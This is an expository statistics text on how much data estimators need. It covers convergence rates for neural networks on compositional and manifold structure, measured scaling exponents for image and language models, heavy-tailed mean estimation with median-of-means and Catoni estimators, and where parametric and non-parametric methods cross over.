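Another possibility is that the function is a chain of simple steps. The mark might depend on knowledge and alertness, knowledge on study and attendance, and alertness on sleep and exercise. There are four measurements, but no step has more than two inputs. In *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (2017), Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved that, for suitable networks fitted by least squares, a step with K inputs and smoothness p of at least 1 contributes an error of about n^(−2p/(2p+K)).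 The step whose error shrinks most slowly determines the overall rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Suppose a function combines 100 measurements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, with p = 1 at every step. Halving the error takes four times as much data, rather than the 2⁵¹ times needed without this structure.

Additive models are a special case. They first apply a separate curve to each input, then add the results. The addition involves all d inputs, but it is infinitely smooth, so it does not slow the convergence rate.

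Deep networks suit this structure because, as Kohler explains, a composition of networks is itself a network. If small networks can approximate the separate steps, a deeper network can approximate the whole chain without many more weights. A nearest-neighbour method that measures distance over all 100 variables has no comparable way to use the intermediate results.

The assumption mostly restricts how smooth the steps must be. Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that every continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. So if the steps only had to be continuous, the assumption would exclude no continuous function. But the one-variable functions in Kolmogorov's construction are generally very rough, so the fast rates do not apply to them.

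The third possibility is that the measurements lie on a surface of lower dimension d*, which mathematicians call a manifold. For example, photographs of a cup on a turntable may have 10,000 pixels each, but if only the angle changes, they all lie on a single closed curve in 10,000-dimensional space. A small region of the surface with width h contains about nh^(d*) observations, so d* replaces d in the balance between bias and variance, and the rate becomes n^(−2p/(2p+d*)).

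Nearest-neighbour regression has this advantage too. Samory Kpotufe proved in 2011 that it adapts to the dimension of the surface, since its neighbours automatically come from the surface.

*Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) combines the last two assumptions. Each step in the chain may have many inputs if the combinations that occur form a low-dimensional set. The hardest step again determines the rate. The result concerns networks that minimise the error on the sample.

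### Do trained networks exploit the structure?

Most of these results concern least-squares networks. For networks trained by gradient descent, the answer depends on the structure.

Kohler describes earlier work with Krzyżak that adapted a trained network to functions in which small groups of variables interact. Its convergence rate depends on the size of the groups, but the result requires a penalty on the weights and covers only functions with smoothness one half.

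Another result assumes strong smoothness instead of low dimension. In 1994 Andrew Barron proved that the error of a least-squares network with one hidden layer falls roughly like 1/√n in any dimension if the function's high-frequency components are small enough. Kohler points out that this condition basically requires functions of more variables to be smoother. According to Kohler and colleagues, Braun and others proved in 2024 that networks trained by gradient descent also have a dimension-free rate under this condition.

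Kohler and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for data on a surface, their trained network achieves a rate arbitrarily close to n^(−2p/(2p+d*)), even when successive observations depend on one another, as long as the dependence fades quickly. But the range of the initial weights has to be set using both p and d*, so the method does not adapt automatically to the surface's dimension. A user could try several values and compare them on held-out data, but the theorem does not cover that procedure. The theorem also requires a network far too large to build. If each observation has ten measurements and the observations lie on a curve, with p = 1, the number of subnetworks must grow faster than n raised to a power of several million.

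For general chains of smooth functions, the question was still open in April 2026, but there are proofs for narrower cases. In 2022, Alexandru Damian, Jason Lee and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi studied polynomials of d normally distributed inputs that depend on only a few weighted sums of those inputs. They proved that, under a further condition on the polynomial, a version of gradient descent finds the relevant sums from roughly d² observations. Training the inner weights helps here, because a method with fixed features would need about d^k observations for a polynomial of degree k. With 100 inputs and degree 4, ignoring constants, that is ten thousand observations with training and a hundred million without.

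### How fast does the error of real networks fall?

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu also measured the rate directly, by training networks on samples of increasing size. They reported that test error in several tasks fell in proportion to n^(−α) over a wide range of sample sizes n, with α mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. For sorting photographs from the ImageNet collection into categories, α was about 0.31, so halving the error took about nine times as much data.

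A photograph at the resolution commonly used for this task consists of about 150,000 numbers. With d = 150,000 and p = 1, Stone's exponent would be 0.000013, and halving the error would take 2^75,000 times as much data. This is consistent with the results of Hestness and colleagues because Stone's rate is for the worst function with a given smoothness, and they measured one task. The relationship between photographs and their labels is evidently far from the worst case.

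Low dimension alone may not account for the difference. Phillip Pope and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the ImageNet photographs lie near a surface of 26 to 43 dimensions. With p = 1, that gives an exponent between 0.04 and 0.07. An exponent of 0.31 would require the function on the surface to have a smoothness of about 6 to 10, or some further structure such as a chain of simple steps. The comparison is rough, because classification error can fall faster than squared error. The exponent also depends only on d*/p, so a measured curve cannot show whether the function is rough on a low-dimensional surface or smooth on a higher-dimensional one.

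For language models, the measured exponent depends on whether researchers separate out the error that no model could remove. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that the total prediction loss fell with exponent 0.095, so halving it would take about 1,500 times as much text. But some of that loss comes from the unpredictability of text itself, which corresponds to the Bayes risk. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated this floor and found that the loss above it fell with exponent 0.28, so halving that part would take 12 times as much text. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the same data in 2024 and obtained an exponent of 0.37, which reduces the requirement to about 7 times as much text.

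In 2026 Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues derived the exponent for language models from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between words fades as they get farther apart, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next word. Their predictions matched the measured curves of models they trained on two text collections. Neither property is a measure of smoothness or a number of dimensions, so Stone's formula with a small d may not be the best explanation for text.

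All these exponents describe samples that are already large. Hestness and colleagues divide the learning curve into three parts. In the first, the network does little better than guessing. In the second, the error follows the power law, and in the third it levels off near its minimum. A teacher with four hundred students and a hundred measurements may still be in the first part, and we can't tell from the exponent where that part ends.

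## What do noisy or heavy-tailed outcomes do to the guarantee?

A student's outcome can be hard to predict even when the sample contains many close neighbours, because the neighbours' outcomes may vary widely. The sample is then dispersed in its outcomes instead of its inputs. For ordinary noise, we can calculate how many more observations we need. But if much of the mean comes from rare, very large outcomes, we may not be able to say in advance what sample size would be enough.

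### Tripling the noise

Suppose the teacher wants to predict an exam mark, and the marks of students with the same study hours have a standard deviation of 10. The average mark of 25 such students has a standard deviation of 10/√25, or 2 marks. The precision of this average depends on the number of observations divided by the variance of the noise. If individual marks had a standard deviation of 30, the variance would be nine times as large, so the teacher would need nine times as many students, or 225, for the same precision.

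A local average also has a bias, but the same ratio determines the best possible error. Ben-Hamou and Guyader (2023), in *On deviation probabilities in non-parametric regression with heavy-tailed noise*, give Stone's rate in a form that includes the noise, for functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. Up to a constant that depends on d, the best possible squared error is

(σ²/(ρn))^(2/(d+2)).

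Here σ² is an upper limit on the noise variance, and ρ sets a minimum density for the observations, so that a ball of radius r around any possible observation contains at least a share ρrᵈ of the population.

Tripling the noise multiplies this squared error by about 4.3 with one measurement per student, but by only 1.4 with ten. It has the same effect as losing eight-ninths of the data, which makes little difference in ten dimensions because the error there falls so slowly as data is added. In both cases, the teacher needs nine times as many students to get back to the old error.

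The formula includes both kinds of dispersion. If students' measurements covered twice the range on each of ten scales, ρ would fall by a factor of 2¹⁰, and the teacher would need about a thousand times as much data. When each student is measured on many scales, noise is usually a smaller problem than the spread of the measurements.

Pass-or-fail outcomes coded as 0 or 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. Exam marks also fall within fixed limits, which limits their variance. Costs, incomes and losses often have no useful upper limit, so their variance can be very large or infinite.

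### One customer in ten thousand

Suppose that each year one in 10,000 of an insurer's customers has an accident that costs 1,000,000, and the others cost nothing. The mean cost is 100 per customer, but the insurer doesn't know this and estimates it from a sample of 1,000.

About 90 per cent of samples (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) contain no accident and have an average of zero. About 9 per cent contain exactly one accident and have an average of 1,000. The rest have an average of 2,000 or more. The average over all possible samples is 100, the true mean, but every individual sample average is off by at least 100. In the samples without an accident, every customer costs the same, so the observed variation does not reveal the risk either.

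The sample average is consistent, but it takes about a million customers, with about 100 accidents among them, to bring its typical error down to 10 per cent of the mean.

A flexible method makes this harder because it averages over fewer customers for each prediction. Suppose the insurer has data on 100,000 customers and predicts the cost at each age from the 1,000 customers closest in age. The prediction is zero at about 90 per cent of ages and at least 1,000 at the others, even if age has no effect on cost. These local averages have a typical error of 316 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for a single average over all 100,000 customers.

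### The law of large numbers gives no rate

The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of independent observations converges to the mean whenever the mean exists. It applies to the insurer's problem, and would still apply if one customer in a million cost 100 million, or more generally if one in N cost 100N. The mean is 100 for every N, but a sample is unlikely to contain an accident until its size n is comparable to N. *Submultiplicative Glivenko-Cantelli and Uniform Convergence of Revenues* (2017) uses a similar example to show that the mean alone cannot determine a sufficient sample size.

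A different estimator wouldn't help. At a second company, one customer in N might bring in 100N instead of costing it, making the mean cost −100. If N is much larger than n, a sample of n customers from either company is almost always all zeros. Any estimator then gives the same answer for both companies, and that answer must be wrong by at least 100 for one of them. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, use such a pair to show that if we know only an upper limit on the average absolute deviation from the mean, no sample size guarantees an error below half that limit. Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved a related result about tests and confidence intervals in 1956.

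As with universal consistency, each N has its own sufficient sample size, but none suffices for every N.

*Distribution-uniform strong laws of large numbers* (2024) gives an exact condition for the average to converge uniformly over a class of distributions. However small an amount we pick, there must be one threshold for the whole class beyond which values contribute less than that amount to each distribution's mean absolute value. The insurance examples fail this condition because, whatever the threshold, the whole mean of 100 comes from values beyond it once N is large enough. If the condition also holds for the observations raised to a power q between 1 and 2, the error shrinks faster than n^(−(1−1/q)), which is n^(−1/3) for q = 3/2.

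Some distributions have no mean. The best-known is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails. The average of n Cauchy observations has the same distribution as a single observation. For the standard version, centred at zero, the average is more than 1 away from the centre half the time, whether n is ten or ten million. The sample median does converge to the centre, and half the time it is within about 0.11 of it with 100 observations and within 0.011 with 10,000.

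Medians work in non-parametric regression too. The method in *Robust nonparametric estimation via wavelet median regression* (2008) first takes medians of small groups of neighbouring outcomes. The noise in these medians is nearly normal, even if the original noise was Cauchy, so a standard method for normal noise can then estimate the regression function from them.

But a median is a different target from a mean. The insurer's median cost is zero, so an insurer that charged the median would soon go bankrupt. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Nicholas Taleb makes this objection to robust statistics, arguing that a measure that hardly changes after an extreme event may be stable because it is uninformative. I would not extend the objection to every problem. The insurer needs the mean because it has to pay the total, but a teacher who wants to predict a typical student's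 mark can use the median.

### How many observations replace thirty normal ones?

If the mean exists but the variance is infinite, the sample average converges more slowly than usual. In many such distributions, the chance of a value above x falls like x^(−α) for large x. The tail exponent α must be above 1 for the mean to exist and above 2 for the variance to be finite. For α between 1 and 2, the error of the sample average shrinks like n^(−(1−1/α)).

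Taleb's book lists how many observations from such a distribution give as stable an average as 30 normal ones. It uses stable distributions, a family in which the sum of several observations has the same shape as a single one. The family includes the normal distribution, at α = 2, and the Cauchy, at α = 1. The third column below gives the book's figures for symmetric distributions with the same scale parameter as the normal. At equal scale, a single observation from a heavier-tailed distribution already has a larger average deviation. The last column removes this initial difference, so it reflects only how much more slowly averaging reduces the deviation.

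| α | Data needed to halve the error | Match for 30 normal observations, equal scale | Equal average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 4 times | 30 | 30 |
| 3/2 | 8 times | 567 | 165 |
| 5/4 | 32 times | 574,634 | 4,930 |
| 9/8 | 512 times | 6.09 × 10¹² | 4.4 million |

A finite variance does not make the average behave as if the data were normal. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure, κ, that also covers these cases. Let M(n) be the average absolute deviation of a sum of n observations from its mean. Then κ is the number for which

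M(n) = M(1) · n^(1/(2−κ)).

For normal data M(n) grows like √n, so κ is 0. If κ is close to 1, the sum's deviation grows almost as fast as n and averaging hardly helps. κ generally changes with n, so it can describe samples of a particular size as well as the limit.

Taleb reports that matching 30 normal observations takes 120 observations from a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of stock returns, and 543 from a one-sided Pareto distribution with α = 3. Both distributions have finite variance. These figures are too high because they come from a shortcut formula that doesn't follow from the definition of κ. The exact formula in the paper's appendix gives 44 for the Student distribution, and the paper's table of κ implies about 60 for the Pareto. Tails do matter even when the variance is finite, as Taleb says, but in these two examples they increase the required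 sample size by a factor of about 1.5 or 2, rather than 4 or 18.

### Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator

For distributions with a given variance σ², no estimator has a smaller worst-case mean squared error than the sample average. But Olivier Catoni pointed out in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010) that other estimators can do better if we care about the chance of a very large error. Lugosi and Mendelson survey these estimators in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019).

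Let δ be the chance of failure we are willing to accept. If we know only the variance, the best general bound on the error of the sample average is essentially σ/√(nδ), which follows from Chebyshev's inequality. Reducing δ from 5 per cent to one in a million makes this bound about 220 times as wide, whereas for normal data the error exceeded with probability δ grows by a factor of about 2.5.

Median-of-means divides the sample into k blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. If a block has m observations, Chebyshev's inequality puts its average within 2σ/√m of the true mean at least three-quarters of the time. The median can be farther away only if at least half the blocks are, and the chance of that is at most e^(−k/8). With about 8 log(1/δ) blocks, the error is therefore at most

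σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ.

Catoni's estimator keeps all the observations together but reduces the influence of distant ones. The sample average is the value y at which the differences Xᵢ − y sum to zero. Catoni first multiplies each difference by a constant, then replaces a positive result x by log(1 + x + x²/2) and treats negative ones symmetrically. An observation with x = 1,000 then counts about 14 times as much as one with x = 1, instead of 1,000 times. With a suitable constant, the error is below

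σ√(2 log(1/δ)/(n − 2 log(1/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The table gives the three bounds for 1,000 observations, as multiples of σ. It ignores the rounding of block sizes.

| Accepted chance of a larger error | Sample average | Median-of-means | Catoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.086 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| One in a million | 32 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

When the accepted chance of failure is 5 per cent, the bound for median-of-means is worse than the bound for the plain average. It becomes better only when that chance is below about 0.6 per cent. Catoni's bound is better throughout, and its leading constant, √2, is the best possible.

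Both bounds assume a finite variance. To calculate either one, we need an upper limit on that variance. Catoni's estimator also needs this limit to produce its estimate. Van Parys and Zwart describe a 2022 estimator by Jasper Lee and Paul Valiant that doesn't need the variance but achieves the same leading constant only asymptotically. The user must also choose δ in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson show that if we know only that the variance is finite, no single estimator can have bounds of this quality for very different values of δ.

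These estimators do little for the insurer. The standard deviation of the cost per customer is about 10,000, so with 1,000 customers Catoni's estimator is guaranteed to fall within 862 of the mean at least 95 per cent of the time, but the mean is only 100. No estimator could guarantee better than about 620 at this variance, because even the sample average of normal data, which is optimal for such data, misses by more than that 5 per cent of the time. Median-of-means with 24 blocks almost always returns zero, even when the sample contains an accident, and will usually do so until each block has about 7,000 customers, or nearly 170,000 in all. Zero is well within the guaranteed distance of the true mean, so the result is consistent with the theorem, but the insurer can't use it to set a price.

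Median-of-means also works for some distributions with infinite variance. Let μ be the mean. If the expected value of |X − μ|^k is below a known bound for some k between 1 and 2, the error shrinks like n^(−(1−1/k)). *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) gives the corresponding squared-error rate, which no estimator can improve. At k = 1 the exponent is zero, so there is again no rate.

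### The same remedies for curves

Ben-Hamou and Guyader apply median-of-means to nearest-neighbour and kernel estimates. They divide the sample into about log(1/δ) blocks, compute an estimate of the curve from each, and take the median at every point. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at a given point is at most proportional to

(σ² log(1/δ)/(ρn))^(1/(d+2)),

provided that δ is not extremely small. No method can do better by more than a constant factor. A few corrupted observations do no serious damage either, because each can spoil only one block.

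The exponent still contains d, so the method reduces the effect of extreme outcomes without reducing the number of neighbours needed. The proof sets the number of neighbours or the bandwidth using σ and ρ, which are usually unknown. For mean squared error, a user can choose these settings by checking predictions on held-out data, but Ben-Hamou and Guyader leave open how to choose them for their bounds on large errors. *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means* (2026) extends the approach to sequences of dependent observations, provided that the dependence fades as observations get further apart.

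For neural networks, changing the loss can help. Fan, Gu and Zhou (2022), in *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?*, assume that the noise has a finite moment of some order but may have heavy tails. Least squares then misses the best possible convergence rate, because squaring gives extreme outcomes too much influence. The Huber loss achieves that rate by squaring small errors and penalizing large ones only in proportion to their size. The threshold between small and large errors must depend on the sample size, the smoothness of the function and the number of finite moments, and the user seldom knows the last two.

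### Extrapolating the tail

A parametric model can use ordinary observations to estimate the effect of extreme ones. Suppose insurance claims follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 1.25. The chance that a claim exceeds x is x^(−1.25), and the mean is 1.25/0.25 = 5. The sample mean of 1,000 claims is off by about 30 per cent on average. It is too low in about four samples out of five, because most samples lack the very large claims that bring the mean up to 5.

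Taleb's book recommends estimating the exponent first and calculating the mean from it. The maximum likelihood estimate of the exponent is 1 divided by the average logarithm of the claims. That average is accurate because the logarithms of Pareto claims have thin tails. With 1,000 claims, the mean calculated this way is off by about 10 per cent. The sample average would need more than 200,000 claims to be as accurate.

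This advantage depends on the tail keeping the same form beyond the range of the data. The table compares three cases in which claims follow the same Pareto distribution up to 1,000 but behave differently above it.

| Claims above 1,000 | True mean | Limit of the fitted mean |
|---|---|---|
| A policy limit caps them at 1,000 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| The exponent stays at 1.25 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The exponent falls to 1.05 | 7.8 | 5.0 |

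About 84 per cent of samples of 1,000 claims contain no claim above 1,000, and these samples can't be used to tell the three cases apart. The fitted mean converges to 5.0 in all three cases. The sample average converges to the correct mean in each case, but if the exponent falls to 1.05, halving the average's error eventually takes about two million times as much data.

Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard ran into this difficulty in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012). They fitted three models to the numbers of deaths in terrorist attacks: a power law like the Pareto, a lognormal and a stretched exponential. Likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how probable the data are under each model, could not separate the power law from either alternative. Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 in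 the decade from 2012. A *Discussion* (2014) of their paper points out that the forecasts ranged from 4 to 94 per cent, depending on the tail model and the number of attacks assumed for the decade.

Clauset and Woodard reply in their *Rejoinder* (2014) that attack sizes follow a strikingly regular pattern worldwide, so the frequency of smaller attacks may still give accurate estimates for large ones. This is reasonable if the same process produces both, but a smooth pattern among the smaller attacks can't establish that it does.

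## At what sample size does a parametric model stop winning?

With few observations, a misspecified parametric model can do better than a consistent non-parametric method, even though more data would not remove the parametric model's approximation error. Cesa-Bianchi plots both errors against the sample size and marks where the curves cross. We can calculate this crossover sample size if we assume values for the constants.

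### Where the two curves cross

Suppose a teacher predicts exam marks with a model that has m coefficients. Let σ² be the variance of individual marks around their average, and let b be the typical distance between the true curve and the best curve in the model. The approximation error is then b² and the estimation error is about mσ²/n, which gives a total squared error of about

b² + mσ²/n.

For a non-parametric method we can use Stone's rate, with smoothness p, d measurements per student and a constant C:

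C · n^(−2p/(2p+d)).

The table below gives the squared errors for the illustrative constants σ² = 1, b² = 0.01, C = 3 and p = 2. If marks for students with the same hours have a standard deviation of ten, b = 0.1 means the best straight line typically misses the true average by one mark. A straight line in one measurement has m = 2 coefficients, and a linear model in ten measurements has 11.

| n | Line, d = 1 | Non-parametric, d = 1 | Linear model, d = 10 | Non-parametric, d = 10 |
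|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.110 | 0.273 | 0.560 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.0120 | 0.0119 | 0.021 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.0102 | 0.0019 | 0.011 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00005 | 0.010 | 0.058 |

In one dimension, the curves cross just below n = 1,000. In ten dimensions, the linear model is still far ahead with a million students. Near the crossover its estimation error is negligible, so we can drop the term mσ²/n and solve b² = C · n^(−2p/(2p+d)), which gives

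n ≈ (C/b²)^((2p+d)/(2p)).

With these constants, C/b² is 300. In ten dimensions the exponent is 3.5, so the crossover is at about 470 million students. In one dimension the exponent is only 1.25.

People often fit a straight line to twenty points that look roughly straight, and the formulas support this. With 20 students and one measurement, the line has the smaller error unless b is above about 0.42, which is more than four marks. The line can therefore be the better choice even when the relationship is visibly bent.

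The line also has an advantage outside the range of the data, where these formulas don't apply. Suppose marks rise by two for each hour of study, the sample covers 0 to 20 hours, and a new student studies 30. A nearest-neighbour average uses students who studied about 20 hours, so its prediction is about 20 marks too low, and adding more students from the same range won't correct this. The line predicts the student's mark accurately if the relationship stays straight beyond 20 hours, which the sample can't confirm.

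### How bias and noise move the crossover

The table below shows the crossover for three values of b, with the other constants unchanged and one more coefficient than there are measurements.

| Measurements | b = 0.2 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 990 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 370,000 | 8.5 million |
| 10 | 3.7 million | 470 million | 60 billion |

Halving the bias multiplies the crossover by about six in one dimension and by 128 in ten.

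If the standard deviation of the noise in the marks triples, both methods need nine times as much data for the same error, so C grows with σ². The crossover rises from about 990 students to about 8,900 in one dimension, and from 470 million to 4.2 billion in ten dimensions.

The factor of 128 is misleading when C changes along with b. The table keeps C fixed, so it describes a curve that moves closer to the line but stays just as rough, with shorter bends. Suppose instead that the true curve is a line plus one broad bend, and that the bend becomes half as high everywhere. The curve is then easier for a flexible method to estimate, so C falls too. For a method that fits small straight pieces, and so isn't affected by the line underneath, halving the bend is equivalent to doubling the noise. The crossover then moves by a factor of four, whatever the number of measurements.

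The figure of 470 million is not a forecast for any real problem with ten measurements. If C were 1 instead of 3, the crossover would be at 10 million. In one dimension with C = 1, the straight line's error would be above the non-parametric error at every sample size. The same happens in one dimension with C = 3 if the parametric model has seven or more coefficients and still has a bias of 0.1. C probably shouldn't be the same in one dimension as in ten either, since Silverman's sample sizes for density estimation grow much faster with the dimension than the rate alone predicts. The exponent doesn't depend on any of these choices, and it makes the crossover extremely sensitive to them when there are many measurements.

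### Counting against a fitted curve

Some non-parametric estimates converge as fast as parametric ones, and then a small bias is enough to make the parametric model lose at a relatively small sample size. One example is the share of the sample below some value, as with the waiting times in the first section. This share is unbiased for every distribution, and at the population median its mean squared error is exactly 1/(4n).

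If we fit a normal distribution instead and read the share off the curve, the squared error at the median is about 0.16/n when the population is normal. The fitted curve therefore needs about 64 observations to be as accurate as counting with 100. If the population is not quite normal, the fitted curve also has a bias b, and counting becomes more accurate once the difference between the two variances, about 0.09/n, falls below b². This happens at about n = 0.09/b², which is near 900 observations for a bias of one percentage point, 230 for two points and 36 for five.

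Harrell (2026), in *Parametric Models vs. Empirical Distributions and Ordinal Regression*, compares the same two approaches by simulation, using a normal population and a skewed one with two peaks. He fits curves with two to eight parameters to samples of 25 to 1,000, and concludes that a small lack of fit is enough to give the parametric model the larger squared error. The waiting times are an extreme case, because the fitted exponential was wrong by 13 percentage points and counting is already more accurate with four observations.

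Counting avoids the slow convergence rates because it uses the whole sample to estimate one number. A teacher who wants a whole curve of average marks, or the height of a density, has to average over only the nearby observations, so the estimate converges more slowly.

### When the correct model loses

If the parametric model is correct, b is zero, and statisticians usually expect the model to win at every sample size. Byholt and Hjort (1996) give a counterexample in *Sometimes nonparametrics beat parametrics, even when the model is right*, which they posted online only in March 2026.

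The task is to estimate the density of a normal distribution from a sample. The parametric method draws the normal curve with the sample's mean and standard deviation. The non-parametric method, a kernel estimate, puts a small bump on each observation and averages the bumps. Byholt and Hjort measure each method's error as the squared gap between the estimated and the true density, added up over all values and averaged over samples. They calculate this error exactly rather than with large-sample approximations, which would have hidden the effect.

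The table gives the kernel estimate's error divided by the fitted normal curve's error, for a bump shaped like a normal curve and one shaped like an upside-down parabola. A ratio below 1 means the kernel estimate has the smaller error.

| n | Normal bump | Parabolic bump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| 50 | 1.82 | 1.76 |
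| 1,000 | 4.21 | 4.03 |

The kernel estimate beats the parametric method up to nine observations with the first bump and, narrowly, up to ten with the second. These figures include the error added by estimating the bandwidth from the sample. With the best possible bandwidth, the kernel estimate would win up to 14 or 15. After that, the parametric method's advantage grows because its error falls like 1/n, faster than the kernel's n^(−4/5).

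The explanation is variance. The fitted normal curve has almost no bias, but its height is inversely proportional to the estimated standard deviation, which is very unreliable in a tiny sample. With three observations, the estimate is less than half the true value in 22 per cent of samples, which makes the curve's peak more than twice as high as it should be. With ten observations, this happens in only about 1 per cent of samples. The curve also shifts sideways when the sample mean is off. On average, the fitted curve's error at n = 3 is 82 per cent of the error from reporting a density of zero everywhere.

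A kernel estimate is wider than the sample because each bump has some width. With nine observations and the normal bump, its standard deviation is 1.22 times the sample's. The extra width makes the estimate too low in the middle on average, but it also leads to smaller errors when the curve is in the wrong place. Byholt and Hjort show that with 14 observations and the parabolic bump, the kernel estimate has much more bias than the parametric one but a smaller total error over most of the central region, within about 1.5 standard deviations of the mean.

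They also test the best unbiased estimate of the density, which is the unbiased estimate with the smallest variance. It does worse than the ordinary fitted curve at every sample size. With five observations its error is 21 per cent larger, and with three it is infinite.

### How far the counterexample goes

Byholt and Hjort set the kernel estimate's bandwidth with a rule whose constant is best for normal data, so the estimate uses information that a non-parametric method would not normally have. They consider this fair because the aim is to do well for normal densities, but they also say that most of the more general ways to choose a bandwidth would vary more from sample to sample and so have larger errors.

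The standard way to fit a normal curve, which loses to the kernel in these small samples, is not the best way for this purpose. If the kernel does better because its curve is wider, we can widen the normal curve directly by multiplying the estimated standard deviation by a constant. The exact formula for the parametric error shows that, with three observations, doubling the standard deviation lowers the error by 47 per cent, whereas switching to the kernel with the normal bump lowers it by 30 per cent. With five, multiplying by 1.4 lowers it by 29 per cent, against 23 per cent for the kernel. With nine, multiplying by 1.2 lowers it by 17 per cent, against 3 per cent for the kernel. Both these constants and the kernel's bandwidth are tuned to normal data.

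So the example shows that a correct model can still lose if we fit it with a method that has too much variance, not that assuming normality hurts when the data are normal. Byholt and Hjort consider a related adjustment, multiplying the unbiased curve by a constant below one, and find that the gain is small.

The effect should be larger for models with more parameters. Byholt and Hjort look at a three-parameter family that adds skewness to the normal distribution. When the data are normal, the large-sample error of the three-parameter fit is about 1.4 times that of the two-parameter fit. Extrapolating from their calculations, they guess that kernel estimates would beat the three-parameter fit up to at least 30 observations.

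### The average of lognormal data

Byholt and Hjort's second example is simpler, and its sample-size thresholds are higher. It uses lognormal observations, meaning that their logarithms are normal, as is roughly true of many incomes and costs. We can estimate the mean with the plain average, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. We can also use the lognormal model, in which case we calculate the mean and variance of the logarithms, add half the variance to the mean, and exponentiate the result. For large samples, the model-based estimate is better.

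For small samples the plain average wins. According to Byholt and Hjort, it does so up to these sample sizes:

| Standard deviation of the logarithms | Plain average wins up to n = |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 312 |
| 0.4 | 87 |
| 0.6 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 31 |
| 1.0 | 25 |
| 1.2 | 22 |

These thresholds are slightly too low because the formula behind them, labelled as the mean squared error of the parametric estimate, includes only the variance. The estimate is too high on average, and including that bias raises the threshold to 27 when the standard deviation is 1.0 and to about 350 when it is 0.2.

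Exponentiating causes the trouble. If the sample variance of the logarithms is too large, the exponential turns a moderate overestimate into an enormous one. When the standard deviation of the logarithms is 1.2, the parametric estimate has more than five times the mean squared error of the plain average with five observations, and an infinite mean squared error with three.

The highest crossover sample size in the table, where the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.2, matters least because the data are nearly symmetric and the two estimates are almost equally good. With 50 observations, their mean squared errors differ by less than 0.2 per cent. A crossover sample size marks where the better method changes but doesn't measure how much better it is, and near the crossover the difference is small.

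### Two parametric classifiers

Crossovers also occur between two parametric models. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared naive Bayes with logistic regression. In the versions they studied, both models multiply each measurement by a weight, add up the results and predict a pass if the total is above some threshold, but the models find the weights differently.

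Logistic regression fits the weights that best predict the labels. Naive Bayes separately estimates how each measurement, such as study hours, sleep or travel time, varies among students who passed and among students who failed. It then combines these estimates as if the measurements were independent within each group. That assumption is usually false. For example, students who study more may well sleep less. Statisticians call naive Bayes a generative method, because it models how the measurements arise, and logistic regression a discriminative one.

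With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes. Ng and Jordan analyse a version of logistic regression that minimises the number of mistakes. It converges to the best linear classifier, while naive Bayes converges to a linear classifier that may not be the best. But logistic regression may need a number of observations proportional to the number of measurements, d, to get close to its limit. Under some conditions, naive Bayes needs a number proportional only to log d to get close to its own limit.

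The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each quantity separately. If every measurement is a yes-or-no answer, there are 2d proportions to estimate, one for each measurement in each group. The chance that any particular one is off by more than a given margin falls exponentially with the number of students in the group, so adding a fixed number of students to each group every time d doubles is enough to keep all 2d within the margin at once. With ten measurements, a standard bound guarantees that 335 students per group are enough to estimate all the proportions to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent probability. With a thousand measurements, 565 are enough.

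Small errors in a thousand proportions could add up to a large error in the total. Ng and Jordan therefore assume that a fixed share of the measurements carry some information about the label. The argument would fail if only three of the thousand did. Under this assumption, the typical total grows in proportion to d, as the accumulated error can, and the error seldom moves the total across the threshold. The argument also requires the total to be away from the threshold for most students, which holds if the measurements are independent within each group or not too strongly dependent.

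Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes with logistic regression on 15 public data sets, averaging over 1,000 random splits into training and test data, and found that their predictions held "surprisingly well". Naive Bayes often did better with little training data, and logistic regression overtook it as the training set grew. They reported that logistic regression never caught up in a few cases, mostly on small data sets, and attributed this to a lack of data. A later count found six such cases among the 15.

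That count comes from Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, who repeated the experiments and were less convinced that the pattern is general. They found it in all eight data sets with continuous measurements when they used Ng and Jordan's version of naive Bayes. They found it in six of the eight when they used linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that also estimates how the measurements vary together. With plenty of data, linear discriminant analysis performed about as well as logistic regression.

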